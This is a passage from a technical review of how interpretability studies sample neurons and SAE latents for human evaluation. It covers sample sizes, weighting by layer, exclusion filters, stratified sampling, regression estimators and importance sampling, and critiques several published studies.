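| Depth: 1 image, 1 trial | 0.5475 ± 0.0376 | 80 | 0.039 |
| Depth: 1 image, 3 trials | 0.5484 ± 0.0278 | 240 | 0.030 |
| Depth: 10 images, 1 trial | 0.5509 ± 0.0083 | 800 | 0.014 |

The paper concludes that 60 neurons already match the reference to within ±0.006. That is true of the 80 neurons but not of the network, because the team appears to have drawn the subsamples from those 80 without replacement. The standard deviation fell by a factor of 5.1 between 10 and 60 neurons, whereas a normal bootstrap, which draws with replacement, would have reduced it by a factor of √6, or about 2.4.

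Drawing without replacement explains the figures much better. If the 80 neurons are treated as the whole network, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.098, the formula with the finite-population correction gives 0.029, 0.014 and 0.006, almost exactly what the paper reports. A subsample of 60 neurons is close to the reference mainly because it contains three quarters of the same neurons. A subsample of all 80 would match the reference perfectly, even though those 80 are only a sample of the real network's neurons.

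For the whole network, the error with 60 neurons is 0.098/√60, or about 0.013, more than twice the published ±0.006. The 80-neuron reference also has an error of about 0.011. Colin and colleagues point out that their 80 neurons are only a sample of a much larger population, and they use this to argue for testing more units, but their published error does not account for it.

The comparison between breadth and depth is also uneven because the designs use different numbers of answers. The team set out to compare designs under a fixed budget and noted that three trials on a single image (±0.0278) were less stable than 30 neurons (±0.0142), but the first design uses about 240 answers and the second about 900. The "depth" designs also spread their answers across the most neurons, since each includes all 80.

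When the total number of answers is similar, the pilot supports testing more units. Testing 80 neurons with ten answers each gives an error of 0.014 for the whole network, compared with 0.018 for 30 neurons with thirty answers each. It is also nearly as precise as testing 60 neurons with thirty answers each, which takes more than twice as many answers. So Colin and colleagues drew the right conclusion, although the comparison they emphasise does not support it.

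The pilot also shows that a study should collect its answers on different images. Collecting three answers per neuron on the same image instead of one reduced the standard deviation from 0.0376 to 0.0278, while three independent answers would have reduced it to 0.022. The published spreads imply a correlation of roughly 0.36 between two answers about the same image, higher than the 0.2 guessed earlier in this report.

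The pilot's figures may not carry over to the 2-AFC task, because the pilot probably used a graded score, such as the one for the clicking task. Eighty independent right-or-wrong answers would have varied more than the table shows. The subsampled answers were also probably not a fully random selection from the data, because the averages of the depth designs are all further below the reference than chance would explain with 200 random draws.

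The team based the main experiment on the pilot's results. The clicking task had 1,677 trials per model, spread over 545 latents for CLIP and up to 1,305 for the supervised model ViT-B, an average of 1.3 to 3.1 clicks per latent.

### Sample sizes in current work

Many studies of SAEs score about 100 units. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents from their SAE, which had about a million latents, with 100 random neurons, and inspected 50 of each by hand. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) scored 100 random latents for each training method it compared and described this as standard practice. *Sparse Transformer* used 100 neurons per model.

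A sample of 100 neurons is large enough for some of these comparisons and far too small for others. In *Sparse Transformer*, a language model described each neuron and then classified 20 new examples. The sparse model averaged 0.866 (95% interval 0.82 to 0.91), and a dense model with the same loss averaged 0.605 (0.55 to 0.65). If these are ordinary intervals over neurons, the standard deviation of the scores was about 0.25, and about 15 neurons per model would be enough to detect the gap of 0.26 with 80% power. The paper also includes a smaller dense model that averaged 0.565. Detecting the gap of 0.04 between the two dense models would take about 600 neurons from each.

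Zeng and colleagues found differences that are much smaller relative to the scale. GPT-4o rated each latent from 1 to 5, and the four best methods averaged 4.44, 4.25, 4.16 and 4.15. The text gives no confidence intervals. With 100 latents per method, the new method's lead of 0.19 over the second would be significant at the 5% level only if the ratings had a standard deviation below about 0.69. Its lead of 0.29 over the fourth would be significant with a standard deviation of up to about 1.05. The new method also scored highest at every sparsity level they tested, which is stronger evidence that it is better if they drew new latents each time. The difference of 0.01 between the third and fourth methods is meaningless with samples of this size.

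Some studies use larger samples. To limit computation, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which trained SAEs on medical text, evaluated at most 1,000 latents, with 50 test examples each. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, a sample of 1,000 latents from each of two SAEs could detect a difference of about 0.02 between their average scores. Testing more latents with fewer examples each would probably have made the averages more precise for the same amount of scoring.

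*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* also scored 1,000 latents per SAE, but its main result compares SAEs. Those with higher interpretability scores were somewhat better for steering a model's output (rank correlation 0.30, 95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). The relevant sample size for this result is the number of SAEs, which is 90. These SAEs are not fully independent, because 30 come from each of three language models.

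Van der Ben and colleagues report intervals for all their reliability estimates, and some are very wide. For example, the ICC of fuzzing scores on Pythia across two explainers is 0.30, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.65, so the true reliability could be anywhere from zero to moderate. They also compared SAE designs and found differences of at most 0.44 standard deviations. A study with 250 latents per SAE has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.20 with the same probability would take about 390 latents per SAE.

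Their reporting checklist covers the text collection, the number and selection of activating examples, the number of draws, the explainer and a measure of stability. It doesn't cover the number of latents or an interval around the average, so a paper could meet every item and readers still couldn't tell whether two SAEs differ by more than chance.

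## Which units should be drawn?

A small standard error doesn't tell researchers whether they drew from the right units. That depends on what they want to know.

An evaluator may want to know how likely a person is to understand a unit picked at random from the whole network. This is a question about the average unit, so every unit should have the same chance of selection. Someone who wants to follow a computation from input to output may care more about the average layer, because each layer is one step and a wide layer is not necessarily more important than a narrow one. Someone who wants to know why a model classifies a photograph as a turtle can ignore most of its units and should favour those that influence the decision.

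### The average unit and the average layer

Zimmermann and colleagues drew their 84 units per model in two stages. They first picked a layer from their list, with each layer equally likely, and then picked a unit at random from that layer. They preferred this to a plain random draw because convolutional networks typically have more units in their later layers, which would have dominated the sample.

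In ResNet-50, for example, the main blocks contain 48 convolutional layers. The first and last stages each have nine of these layers (19%), but the last stage has 41% of the channels and the first has only 5%.

To see how much the choice can matter, imagine a network with just two layers. One has 64 units with an average score of 0.75, and the other has 2,048 units with an average of 0.85. The two-stage draw takes about half its units from each layer, so it gives an average of about 0.80. A draw in which all units have the same chance gives:

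(64 × 0.75 + 2,048 × 0.85) / 2,112 = 0.847

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The gap between them is larger than the three points that separated ResNet-50 from ViT-B/32 in the nine-model experiment. Comparing the layer average of one model with the unit average of another could therefore create a false difference or hide a real one.

The unit average exceeds the layer average by the covariance between the layers' sizes and their mean scores, divided by the average layer size. In the example, the difference is 49.6/1,056, or 0.047. If wide layers are as interpretable as narrow ones, the two averages are the same.

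Researchers who know which layer each unit came from can convert one average into the other by weighting each score by the inverse of the unit's selection probability. On each two-stage draw, a given unit in the small layer has a chance of 1/2 × 1/64, or 1 in 128. A given unit in the large layer has a chance of 1/2 × 1/2,048, or 1 in 4,096. The weights are therefore 128 and 4,096, so each unit from the large layer counts 32 times as much. With 42 units from each layer, the weighted average is:

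(42 × 128 × 0.75 + 42 × 4,096 × 0.85) / (42 × 128 + 42 × 4,096) = 0.847

Researchers can estimate the layer average from a plain random draw of units by weighting each unit by one divided by the size of its layer.

The conversion makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted units determine most of the result. If scores vary equally in every layer, a weighted sample is about as precise as (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*² equally weighted units, where *w* is a unit's weight. Given the sizes of ResNet-50's 48 layers, 84 two-stage draws estimate the unit average about as precisely as 40 plain random draws, and 84 plain random draws estimate the layer average about as precisely as 35 two-stage draws. Choosing the wrong draw wastes more than half the sample, so researchers should decide which average they want to estimate before drawing units.

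### Which layers are on the list?

The average layer also depends on what counts as a layer. Zimmermann and colleagues listed convolutional layers, normalisation layers and the outputs of blocks with skip connections (shortcuts that carry a block's input past it). They left out the very first convolutional layers because people can interpret those more directly by looking at the filters.

For some models, the units came from a shorter list of layers. Those from GoogLeNet came only from the last layers of each inception block, a group of convolutions that run in parallel, because earlier studies had done the same. Those from the vision transformers came only from the feedforward layers. The published averages therefore cover different parts of the network in different models.

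Sampling the ends of GoogLeNet's blocks but not the layers inside them is probably not the main reason for its good result, which none of the other eight models beat. GoogLeNet also ranked first in the later MIS census, which covered nearly all of its layers. The shorter list could still have helped it if the ends of its blocks are easier to interpret than the inner layers.

ResNet-50's list includes most channels twice, once as the output of a convolution and once as the output of the normalisation layer that follows it. After training, the normalisation layer only multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another, which leaves the ranking of the images unchanged, or reverses it if the multiplier is negative. The block outputs therefore have less weight in the average than they would if each channel appeared once. The effect on the score is probably small, but another team could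 reasonably draw up a different list and get a slightly different average.

### Units that matter to the model's decisions

Colin and colleagues chose latents by their influence on the model's predictions. They studied only the final representation of each of their six vision models and trained one SAE on it, with 3,840 latents for the smallest model, ViT-S, and 7,680 for each of the others. They then selected latents as follows:

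1. They trained a simple linear classifier on top of each model to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories.
2. They grouped these categories into 559 broader classes and picked one random photograph from each. All six models received the same 559 photographs.
3. For each photograph, they estimated how much each latent contributed to the classifier's prediction, by multiplying the latent's activation by the gradient of the prediction with respect to it.
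4. They discarded dense latents, which they defined as those active on more than 10% of image patches, and kept the three most important of the rest.

This gives 559 × 3, or 1,677, trials per model. The same latent can be important for several photographs, so the number of distinct latents is smaller and varies between models. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Distinct latents | Share of its SAE | Trials per latent |
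|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 1,012 | 26% | 1.7 |
| ViT-B | 1,305 | 17% | 1.3 |
| DINOv2 | 1,119 | 15% | 1.5 |
| DINOv3 | 1,018 | 13% | 1.6 |
| SigLIP | 896 | 12% | 1.9 |
| CLIP | 545 | 7% | 3.1 |

This method has the advantage of comparing latents that have similar functions. If CLIP and DINOv2 both recognise the same traffic light, the test measures how well people understand the latents each model used to recognise it. With a random draw from each SAE, a model could score badly because its SAE has many obscure latents that hardly affect any prediction. Using the same photographs for every model also prevents any model from getting an easier set by chance.

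However, the results do not describe all the latents, because between 74% and 93% of the latents in each SAE were never tested. Weighting can't correct for this. Inverse weights work only if every unit had some chance of selection, and a latent that is never among the top three for any photograph could not have been selected.

The paper is not entirely consistent about its target population. Its appendix calls model-level interpretability "a property of a model's full feature population" and uses this to argue for testing many latents instead of a few thoroughly. But testing more latents makes a sample more representative of the full population only if the selection doesn't favour some kinds over others. Even 1,305 latents chosen for their importance could differ in average interpretability from the other 6,375. The chosen latents could be clearer, if they correspond to recognisable objects,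 or more obscure, if the classifier relies on subtle combinations of features.

The task used to select the latents matters too. Colin and colleagues' main result is that the four foundation models, which were trained for general use, are less interpretable than ViT-B, a supervised model of the same size. Supervised models learn from labelled categories, so the latents that matter most for sorting photographs into categories may be unusually clear in these models. The team could easily test this conjecture by selecting latents with the linear classifiers they also trained for segmentation, which labels every part of an image.

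A random sample of latents from each SAE would show whether the important latents are typical. At the study's rate of about 9 cents per answer, collecting one answer for each of 300 random latents in all six models would cost around $160. Alternatively, researchers could draw a sample that favors important latents but gives every latent at least a small chance of selection. They could then use different weights to estimate both the average for important latents and the average for all latents from that one sample.

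When latents are reused across trials, an average over trials gives a latent that was important for ten photographs ten times the weight of one that was important for only one. This is appropriate if the target is the typical latent behind a prediction, but each latent should count once if the target is the typical important latent. The choice makes the most difference for CLIP, whose latents appear in about three trials each.

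### Exclusions are part of the result

The sampling frame is the list of units left to sample from after researchers remove any they don't want to test. With SAEs, they commonly remove latents that are dead (never active on the text or images used), rarely active, or dense. A dead latent has no behaviour to explain, and a rarely active one may provide too few examples for an explanation. But a rarely active latent does respond to something, so removing it changes which part of the SAE the average describes.

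These exclusions can remove most of a sample. Van der Ben and colleagues picked 2,000 latents at random from their SAE for Apertus-8B and ran four collections of text through the model. Only 264 latents passed the activation threshold on at least one collection. Requiring ten activating examples would leave 130. For Pythia-160M, they started with 300 latents, of which 258 were active and 143 had ten examples.

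A score that requires ten examples would cover 48% of the latents drawn for Pythia but only 6.5% of those drawn for Apertus. Many latents had too few examples partly because each collection contained only 320,000 tokens (10,000 passages of 32 tokens). A latent that activates less than once per 32,000 tokens would be expected to have fewer than ten examples. Coverage also depends on the threshold for counting an activation, which was 0.1 for Pythia and 100 for Apertus because the two SAEs' activations are on very different scales.

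The authors note that the choice of corpus introduces a small selection bias. "Small" is fair for the differences between their corpora, since 221 to 244 Apertus latents were active on each. It would understate the bias in a claim about the whole SAE, because about 87% of the latents they drew had dropped out before any scoring. Their study measures how stable scores are, so it doesn't need a claim about the whole SAE, but a paper that reports an SAE's average interpretability usually does.

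A filter can raise the average without any change to the network or the SAE. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents: 500 common ones that average 0.85, 300 occasional ones that average 0.75, and 200 rare ones that average 0.60. A filter that requires at least one activating example removes half the rare latents. Requiring at least ten removes all the rare latents and half the occasional ones.

| Latents included | Number | Average score |
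|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0.770 |
| At least one example | 900 | 0.789 |
| At least ten examples | 650 | 0.827 |

The strictest filter adds 0.057 to the average. If two teams evaluated identical SAEs and only one used this filter, that team's SAE would seem better. Testing more latents would only make this false difference more statistically significant. If rare latents were clearer than common ones, the same filter would lower the average instead.

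In *ScopeSAE*, for example, Zeng and colleagues drew 100 latents for each training method, but only from those they had already classified as "interpretable". A latent qualified if it had an activation above 15 and was active in at least four contexts in an evaluation text of 10 million tokens. These criteria don't test whether anyone can understand the latent.

Each SAE had 16,384 latents. The filter kept 5,319 of them (32%) for the team's new method, 2,916 (18%) for TopK, a standard SAE design, and 2,784 (17%) for RouteSAE, which chooses among several layers. Most of the others were not dead, since 97% of the TopK latents activated at least once. The TopK average of 4.15 out of 5 therefore describes less than a fifth of the SAE. If all the excluded latents would have received the lowest rating, 1, the average for the whole SAE would be about 1.6. If they would all have received a 5, it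 would be about 4.8. For the new method, whose filtered average is 4.44, the corresponding range is 2.1 to 4.8. (These ranges are not in the paper.)

The true averages are unlikely to be near either extreme, but the ranges overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from the filtered scores alone which SAE is more interpretable as a whole. The scores may understate the new method's lead. If stronger and more frequent activity tends to go with clearer meaning, the filter raises TopK's score more, because it keeps a more select group of TopK's latents. But a fixed threshold of 15 may be stricter for some methods than for others if their activations are on different scales.

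Excluding only a few latents can also have a large effect. Colin and colleagues report that their rule against dense latents removed about 7 to 90 candidates per model, at most a small percentage of any SAE. But a latent active across much of an image has many opportunities to influence the prediction, so without the rule, a few dozen dense latents might have repeatedly appeared among the top three and taken up a large share of the 1,677 trials. The 10% limit comes from a 2025 paper whose title describes dense latents as "features, not bugs", so excluding them is partly a choice about which latents the evaluation should cover, as well as a way to remove faulty units.

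Readers can judge a filter's effect if a paper gives the number of units at each step. For Apertus, the counts would be 2,000 latents drawn, 264 active and 130 with ten examples. Readers would then know that the average score covers only those 130, and could work out how far the whole SAE's average might differ from it.

### Hand-picked units

Researchers have often illustrated what a network has learned with units they chose because they were easy to recognise. Borowski and colleagues checked whether this kind of selection affected their main comparison, between photographs and synthetic images called feature visualizations. Photographs helped people more than the visualizations did, whether the visualizations were hand-picked or randomly picked.

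Hand-picking units can bias an estimate of a network's overall interpretability without changing a comparison between two kinds of explanation. In an invented example, people score 0.95 with photographs and 0.85 with synthetic images on hand-picked units, and 0.85 and 0.75 on random ones. Photographs have the same advantage of 0.10 in both groups, but anyone who saw only the hand-picked units would overestimate how interpretable the network is.

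A wider criticism is that striking examples can persuade researchers of more than they have tested. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition and that this had in some cases caused "illusory progress". One of their two case studies covered methods that study single neurons. They wanted researchers to use intuition as a starting point for clear hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong.

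A gallery of chosen units can't disprove the hypothesis that most units are interpretable, because researchers can fill a gallery from almost any large network. OpenAI's explanations scored poorly for the vast majority of GPT-2's neurons, but more than 1,000 neurons had good explanations, enough for an impressive gallery. If only one in 10,000 latents were clear, an SAE with 34 million latents would still have more than 3,000 clear ones.

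Chosen examples are good evidence that something exists, since one convincing case is enough. *Scaling Monosemanticity* begins with four selected latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for brain science. Templeton and colleagues say that they aim only to show that interpretable latents exist in that part of the paper, and that the four are not representative. The team had earlier found interpretable latents in a one-layer model, but it was still unclear whether the method would work on a full-sized commercial model.

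Choosing a few units also allows much more thorough testing. For each of the four latents, Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations by how well the text matched the proposed meaning. The strongest activations all matched it closely, while weaker ones were less specific. The researchers also changed the latents' activations, and when they set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

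*Scaling Monosemanticity* used hand-made tests to examine a latent that responds to errors in computer code. It activated on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, and on other errors such as division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Raising its activation made the model invent an error message for correct code. This much work would be hard to repeat for each of hundreds of units, so selected cases can support detailed claims about particular units that a random sample usually can't.

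However, these examples can't show what share of the latents is equally clear, or whether latents are clearer than neurons on average. Someone who searched as hard through the neurons might have found four very clear ones too. To answer such questions, Templeton and colleagues used their random draws of 100 latents and 100 neurons. Claude 3 Opus explained each unit and predicted its activations on new text, and the latents scored significantly higher on average. Random latents' activations also matched their explanations more closely than random neurons' activations did. The researchers themselves also inspected random samples of latents and neurons, and found that the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

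Because the latents and neurons were drawn at random, these results can support a claim about the average latent and the average neuron, which the four selected latents cannot. For latents, the claim applies only to the SAE they came from. The random latents came from the smallest of the team's three SAEs, which has very few dead latents, while the Golden Gate Bridge and brain science latents came from the largest, where most latents are dead. The paper shows that the largest SAE has some very clear latents and that latents in the smallest are clearer than neurons on average. The random comparison does not show how clear a typical latent in the largest SAE is.

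## Can layer position or automated scores guide the sample?

Researchers know which layer each unit is in, and for an image model they can also calculate every unit's MIS, which takes less than an hour on one graphics card for an average network. If either the layer or the MIS predicts how people will score a unit, researchers can use it to get a more precise average than a plain random draw would give from the same number of human answers.

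### How much does the layer predict?

In the MIS census, Zimmermann and colleagues compared each layer's average MIS with its relative depth, which runs from 0 for the first layer they analysed to 1 for the last. The averages start high, fall over the first fifth of the network, then rise steadily until they drop again in the last tenth.

For convolutional and linear layers, the paper reports a correlation of 0.85 between depth and MIS, computed from the averages of 30 bins that each pool layers from many models. Averaging hides the differences between layers at the same depth and between units in the same layer. The correlations across individual layers, given in the appendix, are much weaker.

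| Property | Type of layer | Correlation across bins | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Convolutional and linear | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Depth | Batch normalisation | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Depth | Layer normalisation | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Depth | Group normalisation | −0.19 | −0.08 |
| Width | Convolutional and linear | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Width | Batch normalisation | 0.41 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.38 means a linear fit on depth explains about 14% of the variance between layer averages. Grouping layers by depth could explain somewhat more, since the relationship isn't linear. But most of the variance between units lies within layers, where depth can't explain it.

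Wider layers also tend to have a higher MIS. The superposition hypothesis predicts this, because features in a wide layer are less likely to share units. Zimmermann and colleagues caution that the link with width may partly reflect another factor, such as depth.

Linear layers had the highest average MIS, followed by convolutional layers, batch normalisation and layer normalisation. The differences are small and are statistically significant only because the census has so many scores. The gap between convolutions and batch normalisation is also puzzling, because a channel should have the same MIS just before and just after normalisation. Batch normalisation either preserves or reverses a channel's ranking of the images, and reversing it swaps the positive and negative images, which does not change the MIS. The gap presumably comes from networks that arrange these layers differently or merge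 them with other operations. If so, it does not help in choosing units within one network.

### Why the human data show no clear trend

In the nine-model experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the human scores of the sampled units in each layer and, for each model, correlated these averages with layer position. Most models showed no substantial correlation. The exceptions were the two CLIP models, trained on 400 million captioned photographs, whose later layers were clearly more interpretable than their early ones. The same two architectures trained on ImageNet showed much smaller correlations. The team suggested that training on very large datasets may make later layers more interpretable at the expense of early ones.

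The human results don't contradict the census, because the experiment was too small to detect a trend of the size the census found. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.03 for the true averages of a network's layers and 0.15 for the measured scores of its units. A unit's score then correlates at 0.2 with its layer's true average. If that average correlates at 0.38 with depth, the unit's score correlates with depth at only about 0.08. With 84 units, a correlation must reach about 0.21 to be significant at the 5% level, and the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.08 is roughly one in ten. For the CLIP models to show a strong trend in such small samples, the standard deviation of their layer averages must be much larger than 0.03.

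Neither localised nor sparse activation predicted the human scores in the nine-model experiment. But Colin and colleagues found that locality was the best predictor of interpretability they tested. They measured how far each latent's heatmaps concentrate on a small part of the image, then averaged this over each model's latents. Across their six models, average locality correlated at 0.91 with scores on the clicking task and at 0.99 with how well people's descriptions matched the latents' images. These correlations are between six model averages, so they don't show that more local latents are easier to interpret within a model. Colin and colleagues calculated locality for every latent they tested, so they could check this with their existing data.

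### A later layer that looks more polysemantic

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) found that layer4, the last of ResNet-50's four stages, was more polysemantic than layer3, the stage before it. This seems to contradict the census. For each channel, Gupta and Kumar collected the 50 image patches that activated it most, converted the patches into vectors with CLIP, and sorted these into two to five clusters. Their polysemanticity index multiplies three numbers: how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match the images' category labels, and how clearly each cluster fits a single text label. The median index in layer4 was higher than the index of three quarters of the channels in layer3.

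The two findings may be compatible. Layer3 ends about 81% of the way through ResNet-50's main convolutional layers and layer4 ends at 100%, so the comparison includes the last tenth of the network, where the MIS also drops.

The index also measures something other than interpretability. A channel that responds to a jumble of unrelated patches gets a low index because the patches form no clear clusters, yet people would find it very hard to understand. People may also do well in the 2-AFC task on a channel with two distinct meanings, despite its high index, if the reference images show both. Gupta and Kumar note that the high-scoring channels in layer3 respond to textures such as fur and stripes, which occur in many categories. Layer4's channels respond to things like dog faces and car wheels, whose clusters match category labels and names more easily. Part of the increase could therefore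 come from layer4 detecting more nameable things.

To estimate how well separated the clusters would be by chance, the paper describes rotating all of a channel's vectors together. But this leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the rotated vectors form the same clusters as the originals. The code presumably does something different. The rankings are also unstable. A ranking made with 40 patches instead of 50 had a correlation of only about 0.42 with the original, and the text-label component had a correlation of 0.21 between two versions of CLIP's text encoder. Patch-swapping experiments do suggest that the clusters are real for the ten high-scoring channels tested, but the index is too unstable to be a good basis for grouping thousands of units.

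### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, researchers divide the units into groups, called strata, and draw a set number from each. Let group *h* contain a share *W*ₕ of the network's units, and let its scores have a mean of *m*ₕ and a standard deviation of *S*ₕ. The estimate for the network is the weighted sum of the group averages:

Estimate = Σ *W*ₕ × (average score of the units drawn from group *h*)

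For a plain random sample of *k* units, the variance of the average has two parts, one from differences within the groups and one from differences between them:

Random draw: variance = [Σ *W*ₕ*S*ₕ² + Σ *W*ₕ(*m*ₕ − *m*)²] / *k*

If each group's share of the sample equals its share of the network, the second part disappears, because the sample can no longer contain too many units from a good or a bad group by chance:

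Proportional allocation: variance = Σ *W*ₕ*S*ₕ² / *k*

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, also takes more units from groups whose scores vary more:

*k*ₕ = *k* × *W*ₕ*S*ₕ / Σ *W*ₕ*S*ₕ

Neyman allocation: variance = (Σ *W*ₕ*S*ₕ)² / *k*

These formulas leave out the finite-population correction. The gain from proportional allocation depends entirely on how much the groups' averages differ. If the standard deviation is 0.03 between layer averages and 0.133 across all units, stratifying by layer removes about 5% of the variance (0.0009 of 0.0178). A stratified sample of 84 units would then be as precise as a random sample of about 88. The gain would be larger in a network whose layers differ more, as those of the CLIP models seem to. If the standard deviation between layer averages were 0.08, stratifying would remove 36% of the variance.

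84 units are too few to give each of ResNet-50's layers its own group, so researchers would have to combine neighbouring layers. Stratifying by layer takes no extra effort and ensures that every part of the network is represented, but it usually won't make the average much more precise.

An automated score can do much better if it separates good units from bad ones. Suppose 80% of a network's units have a mean interpretability of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the other 20% have a mean of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the automated score sorts every unit into the right group. The total variance is 0.0245, of which 0.0196 lies between the groups. Proportional allocation removes the between-group variance and leaves 0.0049, a fivefold reduction. Neyman allocation reduces it further to 0.0041. In a sample of 84 units, it draws 52 from the good group and 32 from the bad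 one, while proportional allocation draws 67 and 17.

This example is unusually favourable. Only the most variable networks in the census had two separate groups, and no automated score sorts units perfectly. The calculation also assumes people's scores contain no noise. Grouping units doesn't reduce noise in the answers, so the gain shrinks when each unit gets few answers. The table shows the standard error of the network's average for the same invented network.

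| Design | Random draw | Proportional allocation | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 units, unlimited answers | 0.0171 | 0.0076 | 0.0070 |
| 84 units, 30 answers each | 0.0184 | 0.0102 | 0.0097 |
| 2,520 units, 1 answer each | 0.0075 | 0.0069 | 0.0068 |

With 30 answers per unit, stratification reduces the variance about threefold instead of fivefold. With one answer per unit, it reduces the variance by only 14%. A random draw of 2,520 units with one answer each is also more precise than the best stratified sample of 84 units with 30 answers each. Researchers who can easily add units should therefore do that first and expect only a small further gain from stratification. Stratification is most valuable when the number of units must stay small, for example because a program must generate synthetic images for each one.

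Neyman allocation also needs estimates of how much the scores vary in each group, usually from a pilot. If these estimates are badly wrong, Neyman allocation can be less precise than proportional allocation, so proportional allocation is safer when the expected gain is small.

### Drawing latents from deciles

Colin and colleagues stratified the latents for their second task, in which participants wrote a short description of each latent. To measure how far people's descriptions agreed, they needed several per latent, which made it impractical to include every latent from the clicking task. They divided each model's latents into ten equal groups by clicking score and drew about 30 from each, which gave about 300 latents and 900 descriptions per model.

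The ten groups are the same size, so drawing equally from each is proportional allocation, and the 300 latents can be averaged without weights. If the score is normally distributed, ten groups capture about 96% of its variance, so using the exact score instead would add little.

The draw guarantees that the sample includes both latents that people found easy to locate and latents they found hard to locate. It probably improved precision less, because at least 70% of ViT-B's latents had received only one click, so their position in the ranking was largely chance. The paper also doesn't report how strongly the two tasks' scores correlate across individual latents. It shows examples of latents that people could locate but not describe, and of others they could describe but not locate, so the correlation would be imperfect even without noise.

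### Correcting the machine's average

Dividing units into groups discards some of the information in an automated score. The regression estimator uses the exact values. Researchers score every unit by machine, have people score a random sample, and use the sample to correct the machine's average. Let *H* be the average human score in the sample, *M* the average machine score of the same units, and *M*ₐₗₗ the machine average over the whole network:

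Estimate = *H* + β(*M*ₐₗₗ − *M*)

The slope β is the average change in the human score when the machine score rises by 1, and researchers estimate it from the sample. Suppose the 84 sampled units average 0.830 with people and 0.890 on the MIS, but the whole network averages 0.880 on the MIS, so the sample contains slightly too many easy units. With a slope of 1.2, the corrected estimate is 0.830 + 1.2 × (0.880 − 0.890), or 0.818.

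The variance of this estimate is approximately:

Variance = *s*²(1 − *r*²) / *k*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the measured human scores and *r* is their correlation with the machine scores. If *r* is 0.80, the variance falls to 36% of its original value, so 84 units give the same precision as about 233 would without the machine scores.

| Correlation with human scores | Variance left | 84 units do the work of |
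|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 19% | 442 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 233 |
| 0.70 | 51% | 165 |
| 0.50 | 75% | 112 |
| 0.30 | 91% | 92 |

The correlation of 0.80 between the MIS and human scores comes from pooling units from nine models, and the correlation within one network may be lower. According to a footnote in the MIS paper, two of the models were tested at several settings, making 14 experimental conditions. If the 0.80 includes units from the harder versions of the task, part of it reflects that both human and MIS scores are lower on harder queries. That part would not help estimate one network's average on one version of the task.

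Researchers can calculate the correlation in their own sample instead of relying on the published figure, although with 84 units it will be imprecise. An observed correlation of 0.80 would have a 95% interval from about 0.71 to 0.87. As long as the human sample is random, a poor machine score doesn't bias the estimate much, but the interval around the estimate stays almost as wide as it would be without the machine score.

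The method could also improve the results of the nine-model experiment without new human answers, since the human data are public and anyone can calculate the MIS. If the correlation were 0.80, the smallest difference between two models that could be detected 80% of the time with 84 units per model would fall from 0.065 to about 0.039. But the machine average has to cover the same population as the human one. The experiment drew layers with equal probability, so *M*ₐₗₗ should be an average that gives equal weight to each layer on the experiment's list.

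Like stratification, the MIS helps less when each unit gets only one answer. In the earlier illustration, its correlation with single answers would be only about 0.30, because one answer is a very noisy measure of a unit. With 2,520 units and one answer each, using the MIS would reduce the standard error from 0.0080 to 0.0076. With 84 units and 30 answers each, it would reduce the standard error from 0.016 to 0.010, which is still higher than the 0.0080 from testing 2,520 units without the MIS.

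If the slope is fixed at 1, the estimate is the machine's average score over all units plus the average difference (human score minus machine score) in the sample. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends this from averages to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients. Its confidence intervals are valid even if the machine's predictions are poor. With a fixed slope, however, poor predictions can make the estimate worse than using the human scores alone. If both scores have the same standard deviation, this happens when their correlation is below 0.5. A later version, PPI++, largely avoids the problem by choosing the slope from the data.

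### Choosing which images people see

Automated scores can also help researchers choose which inputs to test a unit on. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used scores this way to test text explanations of neurons in image models. Earlier human studies usually tested whether an explanation fitted the images that activated a neuron most, which can't show whether it also fits many images that leave the neuron inactive. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore measured the correlation, over all images, between the neuron's activation and whether the image contains what the explanation names.

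To calculate this exactly, people would have to label all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set for every explanation. With three raters per image, that would cost about $600 for one explanation of one neuron. A random sample is cheaper but often useless. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a lizard, more than 90% of random 90-image samples will contain no lizards.

Importance sampling solves this by drawing informative images more often. The most informative images are those where the product of the neuron's standardised activation and the concept's standardised presence has the largest absolute value. The concept's presence is unknown until people label the images, so the team estimated it with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. They added a small constant so that every image could be selected.

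A sample drawn this way contains far too many lizards, so each image needs a weight equal to its probability under a uniform draw divided by its actual probability. This is the same kind of correction that researchers use for units drawn with unequal probabilities. Suppose half of all draws come from the 50 lizard images. Each of these is then 500 times as likely to be drawn as under a uniform draw, so its weight is 1/500, or 0.002. The other images are about half as likely as under a uniform draw, so their weight is 2. If 45 of 90 drawn images show a lizard, the estimated share of lizard images is:

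(45 × 0.002 + 45 × 2 × 0) / 90 = 0.001

This is the correct share, 50 in 50,000. Oikarinen and colleagues used the weights first to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the labels, and then to calculate the correlation.

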